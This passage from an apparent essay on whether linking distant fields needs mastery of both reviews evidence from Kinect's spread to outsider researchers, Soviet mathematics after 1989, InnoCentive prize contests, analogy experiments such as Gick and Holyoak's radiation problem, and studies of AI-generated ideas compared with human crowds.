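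The pivot penalty shows that people find it hard to work in a second field, and advocates of general AI can fairly cite it as a reason to want a machine without that difficulty. It doesn't show that connecting two fields requires mastery of both. A pivot is a change from a person's own past, and may involve no distant combination at all. A chemist who becomes an economist and writes an ordinary economics paper, for example, has made a large pivot.

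### A device that carried knowledge to outsiders

Microsoft launched Kinect in November 2010 so that people could control Xbox games by moving their bodies. Its camera and built-in software tracked movement in three dimensions. Researchers who wanted such data previously had to write complex custom code, and many used cameras that cost $10,000 to $20,000, while Kinect cost $150. Within days of the launch, a Spanish student named Héctor Martín released software that let other devices read Kinect's output, which allowed laboratories to use the device for research. Microsoft had not intended this and at first opposed it.

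Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, studied computer scientists and electrical engineers in the four years before and after the launch of Kinect. Insiders had published on motion sensing before the launch, and outsiders first did so afterwards. Furman and Teodoridis matched both groups with researchers who had similar records but did not publish on motion sensing. The table gives yearly averages per person.

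| Group | Publications | Topics covered | New co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 1.07 → 1.68 | 2.75 → 3.91 | 2.06 → 3.51 |
| Matched with outsiders | 1.09 → 1.02 | 2.71 → 2.67 | 2.05 → 2.13 |
| Insiders | 1.18 → 1.25 | 3.09 → 3.19 | 2.24 → 2.57 |
| Matched with insiders | 1.21 → 1.15 | 3.02 → 2.92 | 2.26 → 2.36 |

After adjustment for other differences, outsiders' publications rose by 65% and insiders' by 9%, relative to their matches. One outsider who had worked on sound waves began to study seizures in infants, using audio and video together to detect them.

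The figure for outsiders probably overstates the effect of Kinect. Furman and Teodoridis identified outsiders by what they did after the launch, so the group leaves out anyone who considered motion sensing and gave up. Researchers whose careers were already about to expand would have been more likely to be included. Outsiders also published more on subjects other than motion sensing, perhaps because the device gave them new ideas or because they were having a productive period anyway. Part of the rise in the number of topics they covered comes from how the group was chosen, since anyone who starts publishing on a new subject is likely to cover more topics.

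Even so, these outsiders used the results of a field they had not mastered. One researcher told Furman and Teodoridis that, in most indoor scenes, people could now get motion data without worrying about how. A packaged tool like Kinect is enough for people without the field's expertise when they need a standard output, such as the positions of a patient's limbs. Someone who has mastered both fields can also change the method when it doesn't suit the problem. Kinect worked badly in bright sunlight, for example, and a user who knew nothing about motion sensing could not fix that.

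Someone still has to see what a packaged tool is good for, and breadth seems to help with this. Nagle and Teodoridis (2020), in *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, compared researchers of similar ability who had no experience of motion sensing. Those who had worked on a wider range of subjects were more successful at bringing Kinect, a motion-sensing device, into their research than their more specialised peers. Their advantage therefore did not come from having already mastered both fields.

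*Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (Teodoridis, 2018) found that the cheap device replaced some of the motion-sensing specialists whom teams would otherwise have needed. It also made it easier for specialists from other areas to take part by collaborating with generalists. This suggests that a tool can replace deep knowledge of the borrowed field, while a person with moderate breadth connects that field to specialists elsewhere. The finding counts against the strong form of premise 2, although the distances were modest, since everyone in the main comparison published in computer science or electrical engineering.

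### The opening of Soviet mathematics

Before 1989 the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' travel and publication abroad, so their results were relatively unknown elsewhere. When the Soviet Union collapsed, mathematicians in other countries had a large body of unfamiliar work to understand. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how organised sets become disorganised. He had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, and then a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

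Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, used this event to compare specialists with generalists. They followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000, and measured each one's breadth from the share of their 1980s papers in each of 33 subfields of pure mathematics:

breadth = 1 − √(sum of squared shares)

A mathematician with all her papers in one subfield scores 0 and counts as a specialist. One who splits her papers evenly between two subfields scores 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29, which is about where the generalist group begins. The researchers compared mathematicians whose subfields had gained most from Soviet work, such as integral equations, with those whose subfields had gained less. They measured output as the number of papers plus the number of citations those papers received.

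In the less affected subfields, where knowledge was changing more slowly, specialists' output fell by 22% relative to generalists' after 1989. The factor by which specialists' relative output changed was 83% higher in the most affected subfields, so their relative output there rose by about 43% (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43).

Much of that gain came from the generalists' losses. Generalists in the fast-moving subfields produced 37% less than generalists elsewhere, after allowing for earlier differences, while specialists produced 16% more than specialists elsewhere. Teodoridis and colleagues argue that a generalist struggles to keep up with several subfields when one of them speeds up, while a specialist can absorb the new results and see what they make possible. Collaborators also moved towards specialists in the fast-moving subfields and towards generalists in the slower ones. The results also held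 in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition with Soviet emigrants for jobs doesn't seem to explain them.

The study is a better test of breadth than of distance. A generalist here may have worked in only two branches of pure mathematics, a much narrower range than the one meant in the argument for general AI. The Soviet results were also often close in subject to their readers' own work, despite the political distance. A specialist in integral equations who read Soviet papers on integral equations was catching up with her own field. The gains to specialists therefore show that deep knowledge helps people use new work close to their own, but provide little evidence about whether it helps them connect distant fields.

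People with more breadth did better in the slower subfields, where the supply of new ideas from inside the subfield was limited, which gives some support to premise 2. But specialists in those subfields also began to collaborate more with generalists and less with each other, so they may have gained some of the benefit of breadth through their co-authors.

### Outsiders after a leading scientist dies

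Outsiders sometimes have useful knowledge that they don't use. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared life science subfields in which an eminent researcher had died early with similar subfields whose leading researcher was still alive. After the death, the researcher's collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the researcher published a little over 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

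The average increase of 8% is modest, and someone who had never collaborated with the star could still come from a neighbouring subfield. But a star's death does not give anyone new knowledge, so the newcomers, or people like them, could presumably have made similar contributions earlier. Azoulay and colleagues think that they were reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active. In these cases the field lacked an opening for outsiders, and someone with broader knowledge would have met the same resistance. Prize contests address this problem directly by inviting outsiders in.

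### Teams of specialists, and the people who connect them

Team papers contain unusual combinations more often than papers by single authors. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming used more than half a million patents to test whether teams also produce better inventions. Lone inventors were less likely than teams to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce a very poor invention. The variety of team members' technical experience explained part of the difference, and it did significantly more to prevent poor results than to create breakthroughs. Colleagues with different backgrounds may therefore be most useful for spotting flaws in an idea.

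This is evidence against the romantic picture of the solitary inventor, but it only partly tests premise 2. A fair test would compare one person who knows two fields with two people who know one each, but most lone inventors don't know two fields. Teams also have more working hours and more contacts, which Singh and Fleming found explain another part of their advantage.

Members of very inexperienced teams have had little time to master one field, let alone two. In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) calculated the share of authors who had never published before on each of more than 29 million papers. Papers with a larger share of beginners still scored higher on the disruption index and combined more unusual pairs of journals. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and for teams of different sizes, and disruption was highest when every author was a beginner.

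However, the correlation between the share of beginners and disruption was only 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation in disruption between papers. Beginners also tend to cite less popular work, which can raise the disruption score even if the research is no more original. Teams with more beginners received fewer citations overall, though their most disruptive papers were well cited. The results suggest that people can combine unusual sources without long experience, but a reference list doesn't show how well the authors understood what they cited, or whether the combination was any good.

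Melero and Palomeras argued in *The Renaissance of the Renaissance Man?* that people with broad knowledge are especially valuable to teams of inventors. A later version of the study, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!*, tracked inventors in the electrical and electronics industry and reported results consistent with a narrower claim, that teams with generalists do better than comparable teams without them when there is no well-defined way to combine the relevant knowledge. When the way to combine it is known, a team can divide the work among specialists and has less need for a generalist to make the connections.

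Coordination may explain why. In *The Economics of Knowing and Knowledge Creation*, Greska (2025) compared teams in online machine-learning competitions, using the variety of code that members had written to judge how specialised they were. Teams of generalists produced better solutions than teams of specialists when coordination was difficult. Greska suggests that highly specialised people may struggle to adapt to the work of teammates with different skills. Hong and Page's model of diverse problem solvers left out this difficulty.

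Some shared knowledge seems to reduce it. Önder, Schweitzer and Yilmazkuday (2021), in *Field Distance and Quality in Economists' Collaborations*, studied joint papers from 1990 to 2014 and found that co-authors had more publication success when their previous research fields overlapped more. High-quality work was also more likely when a specialist worked with a generalist and their fields overlapped. The study covered only economists, and because co-authors choose each other, the overlap may not have caused the success. But the finding fits Teodoridis's account of generalists who brought outside specialists to Kinect. Such a generalist needs to know enough of a specialist's field to work with her. That is far less than the mastery of both fields that the strong form of premise 2 requires, but more than they would need just to exchange results.

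## Contests in which outsiders solve a field's problems

"Broadcast search" means publishing a problem openly so that anyone may try to solve it. Lakhani (2006) named the method in *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems*. A company with a technical problem normally searches for the answer itself, close to what its staff already know. In broadcast search, it describes the problem and the test a solution must pass, then waits for someone elsewhere to recognise that their knowledge applies.

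Lakhani's historical example is the problem of finding longitude at sea. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable method. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the proposals, insisted that only astronomy could supply one. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, was an outsider to astronomy but knew a great deal about clocks. He solved the problem with an accurate clock, though the board recognised him as the winner only after 40 years of effort and a favour from King George III.

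### The InnoCentive contests

The best-known modern evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms posted there. The firms' own scientists had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write a two- to three-page statement that scientists from many fields could follow, with criteria for a solution, a deadline and a prize. The prizes averaged about $30,000. The firm's scientists then judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

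On average, about 240 people read the full statement of a problem and ten submitted a solution. The firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved, or 29.5%. That is a good result for problems that well-funded laboratories had failed to solve, although nobody knows how many the firms would have solved with more time. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) reports that success also varied by subject. Solvers succeeded with 22 of the 71 problems in chemical synthesis and three of the four in materials science, but none of the eleven in biochemistry.

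### How far outside their fields the winners were

The study is famous for finding that people were more likely to win when the problem lay further from their own field. The result comes from a survey of 320 people who had submitted solutions, 39 of whom had won. They rated the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked and other differences, Jeppesen and Lakhani report that each step up the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The underlying coefficient suggests that they mean a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the probability of winning, which would add up to a large difference across the scale.

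However, the evidence for the effect is weak. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. The coefficient behind it reached the 5% level in the main analysis, but not when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out solvers who had worked in teams. Few people in the survey were very far from their own field. In Lakhani's earlier analysis of the survey, winners gave an average rating of 3.35 and other solvers 2.79. Both averages are below 4, so the typical winner was working inside their own field, somewhat nearer its edge than the typical loser. The ratings were also self-reported, and winners knew they had won when they gave them.

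Popular accounts of the study tend to omit its other findings about the winners, who were, if anything, specialists. When people registered with InnoCentive, they chose their scientific interests from a long list, and those who chose fewer were slightly more likely to win, though this result was also significant only at the 10% level. Of the winners surveyed, 72.5% had based their solution at least partly on an existing one, either their own or someone else's, and the losers had done so about as often. A typical winner seems to have been a specialist who adapted something familiar to a problem near the edge of their field.

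In a well-known contest, NASA used InnoCentive to look for better forecasts of solar particle events, bursts of radiation that can endanger astronauts. Bruce Cragin, a semi-retired radio-frequency engineer in New Hampshire, won the $30,000 prize in 2010. He had never worked in solar physics, but he already understood some of the relevant physics, having thought a good deal about magnetic reconnection, the process that releases energy in solar flares.

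Entrants also chose which problems to attempt, so people whose knowledge was very remote may never have tried. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that distance helps up to a point and then becomes a handicap, and that their data cover only the range in which it helps. Self-selection could even produce the result without any benefit from distance. One explanation Jeppesen and Lakhani offer for why women were more likely than men to win is that women entered only when they were very confident of their solution. People outside their own field may have been similarly cautious, in which case they would win more often than insiders who entered routinely.

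A firm's specialists had usually tried the standard methods of their field before the firm posted a problem on the website, and the firm never posted problems that those methods solved. Outsiders may therefore have an advantage on problems that insiders have failed to solve, but not on a field's problems in general.

### A toxicology problem and a crystallographer

An open call can connect two fields. In one case, a firm's research laboratory saw an unexpected pathology in a drug study and couldn't tell what it meant for the drug's toxicity. It consulted leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm, without success, and then posted the problem on InnoCentive. According to Lakhani and colleagues, a scientist with a PhD in protein crystallography, the study of proteins' structures using crystals, solved it within weeks. She used methods common in her field and would not normally have come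 across toxicology problems.

This case counts against the strong form of premise 2. The toxicologists didn't know that crystallography could help. The crystallographer, who didn't work in toxicology, read a short description of the problem and recognised that her usual methods could handle it. The open call let people in every field check whether they had the answer, so the firm didn't need to know in advance which field to ask.

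Lakhani and colleagues found a similar pattern across whole contests. They counted the different scientific interests among everyone who submitted a solution to a problem. If three entrants each list the same four interests, the count is four, and if their lists don't overlap, it is twelve. Problems with higher counts were more likely to be solved, and an increase of one standard deviation raised the predicted probability of a solution by 39%. But problems were less likely to be solved when individual entrants listed more interests. The most successful groups therefore covered a broad range of interests through people who each had fairly narrow ones. Advocates of linked specialists would predict this result, which also resembles Hong and Page's model of diverse problem solvers, cited by Jeppesen and Lakhani. But it is only a correlation, and a clearly written problem might both attract a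 more varied group and be easier to solve.

In a few contests, firms combined partial solutions from people who had worked independently. In another contest, four people won with different approaches to finding an edible polymer that could carry and release a substance. They were an aerospace physicist, a drug-delivery specialist, an industrial scientist and the owner of a small agricultural business.

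These successes depended on conditions that much of science doesn't meet. Someone had to describe the problem without assuming specialist knowledge, which is hard when nobody knows what makes the problem difficult. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that firms may have divided up or framed some of the unsolved problems badly. Success also needed a clear test, so that a firm's chemists could accept a solution they couldn't have thought of themselves. And the firm had to be able to use the solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani think firms would probably have rejected solutions too strange for their own staff to absorb. An open call therefore helps little when the hardest step is finding the right question, or when a field can't agree on what would count as an answer.

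Open calls also take a lot of labour. Surveyed solvers spent an average of 43 hours on a solution. If that holds for all entrants, each solved problem took about 1,400 hours, most of them worked by people who won nothing. Software could greatly reduce this labour by having many specialist systems check every open problem. But most domain tools, including AlphaFold, can't read a description of a problem in ordinary scientific English and judge whether their methods apply, as the crystallographer could with a toxicology problem. The InnoCentive contests are good evidence that specialists don't need mastery of a second field, but they don't show that a system with no general understanding could replace a specialist.

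### Distance and effort

A later study of InnoCentive did not find that outsiders generally do better. Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, surveyed people who had entered contests between 2009 and 2012, using Jeppesen and Lakhani's question about distance. Among 230 solvers, distance by itself had no detectable relationship with winning (odds ratio 0.99, where 1 means no relationship). The plausible range, from 0.76 to 1.29, is consistent with a modest benefit or penalty.

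Effort was a much better predictor of winning. People who spent more hours on their solution were more likely to win. The same was true in the earlier contests, where the surveyed winners reported an average of 112 hours and the losers 33. Distance helped only people who worked hard and drew on a narrow range of fields. Among those who worked equally hard but drew on many fields, people closer to the problem did better.

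Acar and van den Ende explain this by what each group lacks. Outsiders already bring unfamiliar ideas, so they gain most by concentrating on the new field until they understand it well enough to apply those ideas. Insiders understand the problem but tend to return to familiar solutions, so they gain by looking elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that people can acquire some of the knowledge they need after seeing the problem. But the finding depends on how three self-reported measures interact in a small sample, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

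### Roofers, carpenters and skaters

Contest data can't separate the effect of distance from differences between the people who enter. Franke, Poetz and Schreier (2014), in *Integrating Problem Solvers from Analogous Markets in New Product Ideation*, designed an experiment to do this. They chose three groups who all often go without their safety equipment because it is uncomfortable. Roofers' belts dig into the skin, carpenters' masks make them sweat, and inline skaters' kneepads restrict movement.

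The researchers telephoned 71 people from each group and gave them five minutes to suggest improvements to each of the three products, in random order. Every participant was an insider for one problem and an outsider for the other two, so a difference between insiders' and outsiders' ideas could not come from one set of people being more creative. Experts from each market then rated the 639 ideas without knowing where they came from.

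Outsiders' ideas were slightly more novel (by 0.19 standard deviations) but slightly less useful (by 0.22). If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen outsider's idea would be more novel than an insider's about 55% of the time and more useful about 44% of the time. Both differences were larger when the groups had less in common. For example, carpenters have less in common with skaters, who use their equipment for recreation, than with roofers, who are also building workers.

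Contests keep only the best entries, so the quality of those entries matters more than the average. Outsiders' advantage in novelty grew to 0.34 among the most novel ideas, and their disadvantage in usefulness was small and not statistically significant among the most useful ones. These results favour asking outsiders, but the most novel ideas may not have been the most useful, and nobody built any of the products.

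Franke and colleagues identified the connection between the three markets themselves, using two rounds of interviews to find suitable groups and confirm that they shared a problem. The participants, who had ordinary knowledge of a single market, could then supply ideas without having to notice the connection. Some companies look for related fields in the same way. In a project at the manufacturer 3M on preventing infections in surgery, one valuable contributor was a specialist in theatrical make-up, who also had to avoid infection when sticking materials to skin. People looking for such contributors need a broad view of which fields face similar problems, but don't need to know any of those fields in depth.

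### Suggestions that nobody takes up

An organisation can attract distant ideas and still ignore them. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) examined how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. It measured distance by a suggestion's content and by the contributor's structural and personal distance from the organisation. Each kind of distance made the organisation less likely to pay attention to a suggestion, and the effect grew stronger as suggestions accumulated. An open call that attracts more people may therefore lead an organisation to choose more familiar ideas.

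INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game* suggests that many organisations feel pressure to act on a certain share of the ideas they receive, and that busy staff meet that target by picking the easiest to carry out. It recommends asking for perhaps 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone.

The organisations may sometimes have been right to pass over distant suggestions, since some are bad. The experiment with safety equipment gives some reason to expect that distant ideas are, on average, harder to use immediately. InnoCentive's firms also had an easier task than most of these organisations, because they had only about ten entries to judge for each problem and explicit criteria for judging them. Without such criteria, choosing which distant ideas to pursue may be harder than obtaining them.

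Pride can also keep experts from adopting outsiders' solutions. Hila Lifshitz-Assaf studied scientists and engineers at NASA while the agency was running open contests (*Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, 2018). Those who began to see their job as finding solutions wherever they existed adopted ideas from outside, while those who thought of themselves as the people who solve the problems resisted. An AI system that proposed connections between distant fields could meet the same resistance.

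### Human and AI entries

General AI models can now be used to generate entries for such contests. *The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared business ideas submitted by members of the public with ideas a researcher produced using GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The businesses were meant for a circular economy, in which firms reuse materials instead of discarding them. Human judges rated all the ideas.

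*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the crowd averaged 3.51 for novelty. GPT-4 averaged 3.23 when the researcher started a new session for each idea, and 3.47 when the researcher continued one conversation and asked for ideas that differed from the earlier ones. The AI entries scored about 3% to 5% higher for strategic viability, environmental value and financial value. A single general model could therefore match most of the variety of a crowd, but only when asked to vary its answers.

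This contest provides little evidence about joining distant fields, because the judges rated how novel an idea seemed, not how far apart its sources were. It also required no specialist expertise. *The boundary of crowdsourcing in the domain of creativity* found that crowds made up mostly of novices were more creative than professionals on generalist tasks. A business-idea contest is therefore a demanding comparison for the AI, but its results are a poor guide to how the AI would do on a problem in toxicology.

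Results for novelty also differ between studies. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) contrasts the circular-economy contest with a study by Joosten and colleagues, in which ChatGPT's ideas for sustainable packaging scored higher for novelty and customer benefit than those of human professionals. Part of the difference may be due to the human comparison groups, since an open crowd probably has more varied ideas than professionals from one industry.

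Newer work tests groups of AI agents instead of one model. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that such groups did better than human teams. In one example, the agents develop the idea of neighbourhood recycling hubs over successive rounds into public workshops for making things from waste plastic. But these agents are general models that can also discuss digital currencies and public art, so their success doesn't show that a group of domain-specific tools could do the same.

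AI can also give a specialist some of the breadth that a colleague would otherwise provide. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a field experiment on product innovation in which technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. When they used AI, the two groups' proposals became much more alike.

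## Experiments and observation on analogies between distant fields

The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem recognised from a short description that her usual methods would work. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition by showing people the solution to one problem and then giving them another that looks unrelated. A far analogy is a comparison between problems from different fields that have the same structure but different surface features.

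### How an analogy works

In an analogy, a person uses something they understand (the source) to make sense of something they don't (the target). Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, describe up to six steps, mainly retrieving a source from memory, mapping its parts onto the target, adapting whatever doesn't fit, and checking whether the conclusion holds.

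In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explained how people decide which knowledge to transfer in an analogy. One of her examples is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. People apply only some of what they know about the solar system to the atom.

| Solar system | Atom | Carried across? |
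|---|---|---|
| The sun is yellow | The nucleus is yellow | No |
| The sun is hotter than the planet | The nucleus is hotter than the electron | No |
| The sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Yes |
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Yes |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Yes |

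People leave the sun's colour out of the analogy because it is a property of one object, and analogies concern relations between objects. They also leave out the difference in temperature, which is a relation but isn't connected to the others. Mass, attraction and revolution depend on one another. The sun and the planet pull on each other equally hard, and acceleration is force divided by mass, so the lighter body accelerates more and circles the heavier one. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations "systematicity".

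The theory explains which conclusions people draw from an analogy, but not whether those conclusions are true. Physicists later abandoned the idea that electrons orbit the nucleus as planets orbit the sun, even though the analogy is a good one by Gentner's rules.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested whether people could use an analogy from a distant field to solve a medical problem. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't operate on. A strong ray would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

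The source was a story about a general who needs his whole army to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but they contain mines that only small groups can cross safely. He divides the army, sends a group down each road, and has them all arrive at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays and the roads to paths through the body. The match is imperfect, because the mines threaten the army, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. The medical problem as stated also doesn't include multiple paths, so people have to think of those themselves.

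The table combines three of Gick and Holyoak's experiments with students and counts partial solutions as successes. The hint was only that a story the students had read might help.

| What participants had | Participants | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| The story in front of them, with a hint | 47 | 76% |
| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, no hint | 15 | 20% |
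| Three memorised stories, one of them relevant, with a hint | 12 | 92% |
| The relevant story memorised alone, before a hint | 37 | 43% |
| The same 37 people, after a hint | 37 | 76% |

Even 20% probably overstates how many people noticed the analogy. Two of the three who succeeded without a hint gave only partial solutions and said they had not thought of using the stories. Forgetting doesn't explain the failures, since people without a hint remembered slightly more of the fortress story than people with one.

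Being stuck on the problem didn't make the story's relevance easier to see, either. Some of the 37 people had worked on the medical problem for ten minutes before they read and memorised the story. Only 35% of that group then produced the solution without a hint, and another 30% did so after one. A scientist who is stuck could likewise read the paper she needs and not realise that it applies.

These groups were small, but later work supports the pattern. Pedone (2001) gives typical success rates of about 10% without a story and 30% with one, and says that about 50% more succeed after a hint. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, also found that a hint helped significantly. People can be more likely to use the analogy spontaneously when they have read two stories with the same structure. But Needham and Begg (1991) describe an experiment by Spencer and Weisberg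 in which even two stories did not lead to spontaneous use when a different experimenter presented the medical problem in a different ink and typeface.

Retrieving a relevant story doesn't guarantee that people will solve the problem. Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version in which the general divides his army to stage an impressive parade. Only 49% of people who read it solved the medical problem, even with the story in front of them and a hint to use it. In another version, the general finds one unguarded road, which suggests sending the ray down an open passage such as the oesophagus. One participant matched the parts of this story to the problem correctly, but objected that any route to the tumour would go through tissue. She either didn't know that the oesophagus provides an open route or didn't think of it.

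An analogy can also suggest a bad idea. In one experiment, people first tried to solve the general's problem themselves, and many proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another. Of the people who proposed this, 42% later suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 14% of the others. That doesn't help, because the healthy tissue receives the same treatment as the tumour. Someone who borrows from another field therefore needs to know enough about their own to reject the analogies that fail.

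### What brings a source to mind

Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus investigated why people so often fail to retrieve useful sources for analogies. Thirty students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one of the original stories, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again.

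One of the new stories had the same plot but replaced the hawk with a country that makes advanced computers and the hunter with a hostile neighbour. Another kept a bird and a hunter but changed the plot, so that the hunter breaks his promise and shoots the bird. Across all the stories, 78% of those with similar characters reminded students of the original, compared with 44% of those with the same plot. Yet when the students rated how well one story supported conclusions about the other, they gave the shared plots 4.40 out of 5 and the shared characters 2.80, so the comparisons that came to mind were mostly ones they considered weak.

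Critics have argued that people are better at drawing analogies with material they care about. When Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar asked people to think of analogies for a political argument, most of the analogies came from outside politics and economics. But people may have invented some of these on the spot rather than remembered them. Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, adapted the task to control for this. According to Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, they used popular films that participants had already seen. When the new situation looked like the film, 70% used the film in their argument, compared with 30% when only the structure matched. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, again found an advantage for surface similarity, both with films and with well-known public events.

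Other recent experiments suggest the opposite. In *The role of surface and structural similarities in the retrieval of realistic perceptual events* (Raynal, Clément and Sander, 2024), people watched video clips of everyday scenes and then a new one. In one new clip, a birthday guest finds a hair on her cake, gives that piece to someone else and takes the last clean one. People were more likely to recall an earlier clip with the same kind of selfish trick than one that only showed a birthday cake. The researchers also criticise the story of the hawk, because the supposedly superficial match still contains a bird that makes a deal with a hunter to save her life, and so shares part of the original's structure.

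In *Bridging the "retrieval gap"* (Raynal, Clément and colleagues, 2026), participants read short anecdotes and reported any memories these prompted. Memories that matched the anecdote in both setting and structure came to mind most often. But when an anecdote had an unusual setting, such as making up an excuse to avoid an art exhibition, memories that shared only its structure were most common.

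The results may differ largely because some of the structures tested were more familiar than others. Most people already have a category for excuses or selfish tricks, which they can use to find other examples, but they have none for the convergence of weak forces. A scientist looking for help from a distant field often lacks such a category too, so the newer results don't show that far analogies in science are easy to retrieve.

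Experts are better than beginners at recalling cases that share an underlying structure, and Gentner thinks that learning a field's technical terms helps. Melting ice that speeds up warming and a microphone that howls near a loudspeaker are both cases of positive feedback, and someone who knows the term can use it to connect them. Knowing general concepts like this may provide some of the benefit of breadth without mastery of climate science or acoustics.

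### Inside four biology laboratories

In *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar observed analogies in ordinary research rather than giving people problems to solve. He spent a year with four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university and examined 16 of their weekly meetings, four from each. He found 99 analogies, counting one whenever a scientist used another body of knowledge to explain or modify an idea.

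Forty of the analogies drew on the same organism, 57 on a different organism, and only two on something outside biology. One of those two compared a chance result from a method of copying DNA to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both to explain a point, and neither led to a hypothesis. The 23 analogies they did use to form hypotheses tended to draw on other organisms. For example, a researcher might infer what a gene does in the malaria parasite from a similar gene in clams.

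Dunbar concludes that distant analogies are not an important part of contemporary science, and suggests that scientists may have used the famous ones to explain discoveries after making them. His recordings of meetings are better evidence than scientists' recollections, because in interviews afterward the scientists rarely remembered the analogies they had used. But the recordings are weaker evidence about rare breakthroughs. If Strickland and Mourou's meetings had been recorded in the years after they read about radar, the discussion would probably have been almost entirely about lasers, even though the idea from radar had started the project. People from one field also have little distant knowledge to offer each other, so their meetings can't show how useful such knowledge would have been.

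The scientists in the meetings also got around the difficulty of retrieval by searching a computer database. They entered a gene's sequence and looked for similar genes, and 31 of the 57 analogies to other organisms came from such searches. The scientists then had to decide what a match meant. If they knew what the matching gene did, they could propose the same function for theirs and borrow the methods others had used to study it.

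Other people helped with the checking. At one meeting of the HIV laboratory, a researcher drew 11 conclusions from his data, and his colleagues limited, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of them. This suggests that one person can notice a connection and others can judge it.

### Near and far sources in design

Designers also use analogies, and designs are easier to rate than scientific hypotheses. For the problem of electronic waste, an existing recycling scheme would be a near source and edible food packaging a far one. In an experiment reported in *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design* (Chan, Fu and colleagues, 2011), engineering students saw example patents before designing a device. Those who saw patents from distant fields produced more novel ideas than those who saw patents from nearby fields, but also ideas that varied more in quality.

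Three years later, Joel Chan reached a less favourable conclusion about far sources. In *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014) analysed the text of hundreds of concepts addressing a dozen problems on OpenIDEO, an online platform where people post solutions to design problems and list the posts that inspired them. Concepts that built on nearer sources tended to be better. In his thesis, *The Impact of Sources of Inspiration on the Genesis of Innovative Ideas*, Chan (2014) adds that relying too much on far sources can harm ideas. He argues that earlier studies had too little statistical power, covered too few problems and didn't allow for how long real design work takes.

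In the experiments, students didn't have to find a relevant distant patent because the experimenters chose the patents for them. On OpenIDEO, people chose their own sources, and some of the distant ones may have had little to offer. A text-based measure can't easily distinguish a far analogy from an irrelevant source, since both use different words from the problem. The University of Pittsburgh's *Where'd You Get That Great Idea?* cites the finding as a reason not to seek inspiration from random people. This advice is sensible, but a random source is much less likely to share the problem's structure than one picked for that purpose.

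The studies also differ in how they define success. Chan and Schunn (2015) describe the research as divided and suggest that distant combinations may make ideas more novel but not more creative, since creative ideas must also be useful. The experiment with roofers, carpenters and skaters found a similar trade-off between novelty and usefulness.

The number of attempts also matters, because distant sources make quality more variable. In the hypothetical example of familiar and distant inventions, each kind has about a 25% chance of exceeding a value of 12. Familiar inventions are more likely to exceed any lower value, and distant inventions any higher one. A study that counts reasonably good ideas could therefore favour near sources, while one that looks for rare successes among many attempts favours far ones. This may explain some of the conflicting results, but no study here has tested this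 by varying the threshold and the number of attempts.

### Pointing to the right source

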